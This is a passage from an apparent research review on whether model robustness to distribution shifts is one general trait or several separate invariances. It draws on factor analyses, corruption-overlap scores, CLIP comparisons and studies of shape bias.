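| Inference test sets, OPT and OLMo2 | Point in a training run | Yes | Both signs, no pattern | Neither |
| Shifted tests for MNLI and RTE | Pretrained model | Yes | 0.25, down from 0.83 | Unclear |

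Most of the rows fit separate invariances better than a single trait, but several estimates are imprecise. The two rows that favour a single trait have other possible explanations. In one, augmentation helped even without a shift, and in the other, CLIP's training data may resemble the shifted tests.

### The best case for one trait

The strongest evidence for a general trait is that accuracy on several natural shifts predicts accuracy on another. Wenzel and colleagues found this across 31,000 fine-tuned networks, even after allowing for accuracy on unshifted data. They also used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities behind many measurements. Natural shifts had their own factor among the four they found, but averaging over the shifts could have hidden several separate ones. Two of the other factors mainly reflected calibration and how unequally a network treats different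 groups of images. Their method makes the factors unrelated to one another, so it could not have shown that, for example, calibration and robustness share a cause.

CLIP is the other good candidate for general robustness, since it was ahead on every natural shift in OpenAI's comparison. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) examined this advantage using pictures labelled by what makes them unusual. Compared with other ImageNet models of the same overall accuracy on these pictures, CLIP models did better on six of ten kinds of difficulty, including unusual colour, texture and size. They did worse on unusual poses and partly visible objects, and about the same on unusual backgrounds. Some of this unevenness comes from the method, because when two models have the same overall accuracy, neither can be ahead on every part of the test. The study therefore shows where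 CLIP's strengths are, but does not rule out a general advantage that also raises overall accuracy.

### What factor analyses of general ability can add

Several analyses from 2026 examine whether language models' scores on ordinary benchmarks reflect one trait or many. These scores measure ability rather than robustness, but the statistical problem is the same. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that one factor accounted for about 90% of the variance in benchmark scores across models. Adjusting for the models' release dates lowered this share by 24 percentage points. Newer models do better on most tests, so release date is a common cause here, much as ordinary accuracy is in studies of robustness. The other factors still contained useful information. Linear methods predicted scores on four economic benchmarks better with several factors than with one, although methods based on decision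 trees did better with one.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) reached a similar result with 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Two components were enough to predict missing scores about as well as possible, and they explained more than 90% of the variance in every part of the table it examined that had no missing scores. This is a good reason to skip some benchmarks when comparing a mixed collection of models. But we can infer little from it about models with equal general ability, because the analysis did not remove the effect of general ability from the scores.

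The number of factors can also change as new models arrive. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), three components explained 99% of the variance among older models on a set of five benchmarks. When models from after September 2024 were added, it took all five components to explain that much, even though the benchmarks had not changed. The 99% threshold makes this count sensitive to small differences, some of which may be noise.

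Counting components can be misleading for another reason. *BenchScope* (2026) measures the number of effective dimensions in a benchmark with the participation ratio,

(Σ vᵢ)² / Σ vᵢ²,

where vᵢ is the variance along component i. The ratio is 1 if one component holds all the variance and K if K components share it equally. For the four-shift example above, it is 2.3 with one trait and 3.1 with two separate invariances. The one-trait figure is above 1 because each shift also has a specific part. *BenchScope* reports a ratio of 7.9 for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, based on 134 AI agents. This does not mean that the tasks require eight different skills, and the researchers themselves describe it as an upper limit for that particular group of agents.

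### The best case for separate invariances

Laugros and colleagues came closest to the fair test described above, because they grouped the shifts with one set of networks and checked the groups with another. They used a measure from their own earlier work. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, train one network on corruption 1, an identical one on corruption 2, and a third on clean pictures. For each network, they calculate R, its accuracy on corrupted pictures divided by its accuracy on clean ones. The overlap is

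½ × [(R₂ of network 1 − R₂ of clean network) / (R₂ of network 2 − R₂ of clean network) + the same with 1 and 2 exchanged],

or zero if this is negative. R₂ is the value of R on corruption 2. The first fraction shows how much of the benefit of training on corruption 2 a network gets by training on corruption 1 instead. Suppose the clean network keeps 50% of its accuracy on blurred pictures, the blur-trained network keeps 90% and the noise-trained network keeps 70%. Noise training then gives half the benefit of blur training. If blur training gives 40% of the benefit of noise training on noisy pictures, the overlap is 0.45.

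The researchers calculated the overlap for every pair of their 40 corruptions and used a clustering program to group the corruptions into the six categories mentioned earlier. Then, across 21 other models with different architectures and training methods, they correlated the accuracy lost under one corruption with the accuracy lost under another. The correlation averaged 0.67 for pairs from the same category and 0.10 for pairs from different categories.

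This is the pattern we would expect if the invariances were separate. If loadings are similar across categories, it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.15 between invariances. The researchers did not control for ordinary accuracy, and this omission usually makes correlations look stronger, so the result is more convincing. But correlations based on 21 models are imprecise, and an average near zero could hide strong positive and negative correlations that cancel out.

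Separate invariances also explain why a varied set of corruptions might predict robustness to natural shifts better than a narrow set. Suppose robustness to a natural shift depends equally on six unrelated invariances. A perfect test of one invariance would correlate with that robustness at 1/√6, about 0.41. A combined test of two would correlate at 0.58, and a test of all six at 1. The gain Laugros and colleagues measured was much smaller, probably in part because they did not control for ordinary accuracy.

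Their earlier paper has a clearer example. They looked for corruptions that did not overlap with any of the 15 in ImageNet-C and found two. "Border" covers the edge of the picture with a uniform frame, and "obstruction" covers a square inside the picture. The table gives error scores relative to AlexNet's, so lower is better. The texture group contains noise, blur and pixelation, and the other group the rest of ImageNet-C.

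| ResNet-50 training | Texture group | Other group | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| Style transfer | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

DeepAugment had the lowest error on both parts of ImageNet-C but the highest on two new corruptions, border and obstruction. Three of the four special methods did worse than ordinary training on both new corruptions. The researchers chose these corruptions for their lack of overlap, so the example shows that such gaps exist but not how common they are.

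### Is there a single number for robustness?

Hendrycks and colleagues similarly concluded from their natural test sets that a single number cannot describe robustness. Their main argument is that no method they tested helped under every shift.

A single trait could also explain why all four kinds of method helped on ImageNet-C and none helped on the clothing pictures, if it mattered a great deal for the first test and hardly at all for the second. This weakens the argument for separate traits, but the results on ImageNet-A are harder to reconcile with one trait. Self-attention and pretraining helped on ImageNet-A but not on ImageNet-R, while data augmentation did the reverse. No single ranking of the methods fits both tests, although ImageNet-A is an unusual one.

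*Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) tests self-driving systems. Instead of one overall score, it reports performance by how many conditions change and which ones, such as weather, time of day or type of road. It found weaknesses in these profiles that overall scores hid.

### Can one known property explain generalization?

Another way to look for a general trait is to start with a property that might cause it. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested three candidates on 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in how they were trained:

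- Shape bias is the tendency to classify by shape instead of texture. The test uses pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a bear covered in clock faces. People choose the shape 96% of the time.
- Spectral bias is how well a network recognizes pictures that contain only fine detail or only the broad pattern.
- The critical band is the range of stripe widths at which added noise interferes with recognition.

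None of these traits explained performance on all the tests. Networks with more shape bias were clearly less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Among networks trained without adversarial examples, shape bias correlated moderately with accuracy on sketches and other renditions, but not with accuracy on the other kinds of test. The ability to use fine detail came closest to a general explanation, because it correlated with higher accuracy on ordinary images, corrupted images and renditions. But it also correlated with lower accuracy under adversarial attack, and the gains levelled off or reversed beyond a certain point.

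This does not rule out a general trait, because the trait could be something Gavrikov and Keuper did not measure. Their results suggest that it would have to exclude resistance to attacks, which did not correlate with most of the other tests. Those other tests mostly correlated with one another, except the one that used photographs repainted in artistic styles. But ordinary accuracy could account for much of this, because its correlation with the tests other than attacks and repainted photographs averaged 0.79, and Gavrikov and Keuper did not control for it.

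The study also shows why earlier work reached different conclusions. Adversarially trained networks often followed a different trend from other networks. On attacks and renditions, for example, the best of them had a shape bias of about 0.5, and those with a higher or lower bias did worse. A study using the same tests could therefore find a different relationship if it included only adversarially trained networks, or only a few of them.

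### The set of models matters too

The correlation depends on which models people compare as well as on the two shifts, because a trait can create a correlation only if the models differ in it. This third possible explanation fits the evidence better than the first two, which treat the correlation as a fact about the shifts alone.

Suppose effective robustness to noise is G + H + U, and effective robustness to fog is G − H + V. G is a quality that helps with both, such as having learned from more varied pictures. H is a tendency to ignore fine detail and rely on the broad pattern, which helps with noise and hurts with fog. U and V are specific to each shift and vary equally. If all four are unrelated,

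r = (var G − var H) / (var G + var H + var U).

The figures below are invented. The middle columns give standard deviations in percentage points.

| What differs between the models | G | H | U and V | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Amount of noise in training | 1 | 3 | 1 | −0.73 |
| Seed only | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |

The shifts and the way the networks work are the same in all three rows. Only the choice of models changes.

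Robustness to pixelation and robustness to reduced contrast seem to go together in some comparisons of networks but not in others. D'Amour and colleagues found no clear correlation between the two across networks trained with different random seeds, and training on noise improved one and worsened the other. But BiT, which was trained on far more images than ResNet-50, scored more than 35 points higher on both. The comparison is rough, because BiT was also more accurate on ordinary photographs and the noise experiment used different pictures.

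The ImageNet models from Taori and colleagues are a cleaner example because the tests stay the same and the effect of ordinary accuracy is removed. The correlation between robustness on ImageNet-R and robustness to corruptions more than doubled when the analysis included only models with a robustness technique other than adversarial training.

Theory supports the idea that training data can change whether two kinds of robustness rise together or trade off. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) studies how training on adversarially perturbed images affects robustness when a shortcut fails. Such training can make a model rely more on the shortcut. But the paper finds that training with L∞ attacks can reduce that reliance when the shortcut is only moderately common in the training data. It can also do so when the shortcut is very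 common, if the true feature separates the classes clearly enough for the model to prefer it.

Boglioni and colleagues reached a similar view from their text experiments, writing that the partial correlation seems "to not be an intrinsic property even of the testset pair itself". Their evidence for this is limited, for the reasons given earlier.

The correlation still depends on which two shifts are compared. Artificial and real blur correlated strongly across training methods, and ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch were the most closely related pair across Jordan's thousand seeds. In the digit experiments of *Robustness May Be More Brittle than We Think*, methods tended to rank similarly under milder and stronger noise. When two shifts are nearly the same, few differences between models can help with one and hurt with the other, so H stays small regardless of which models are compared. For less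 similar shifts, such as noise and fog, the sign of the correlation can depend on how the models were trained.
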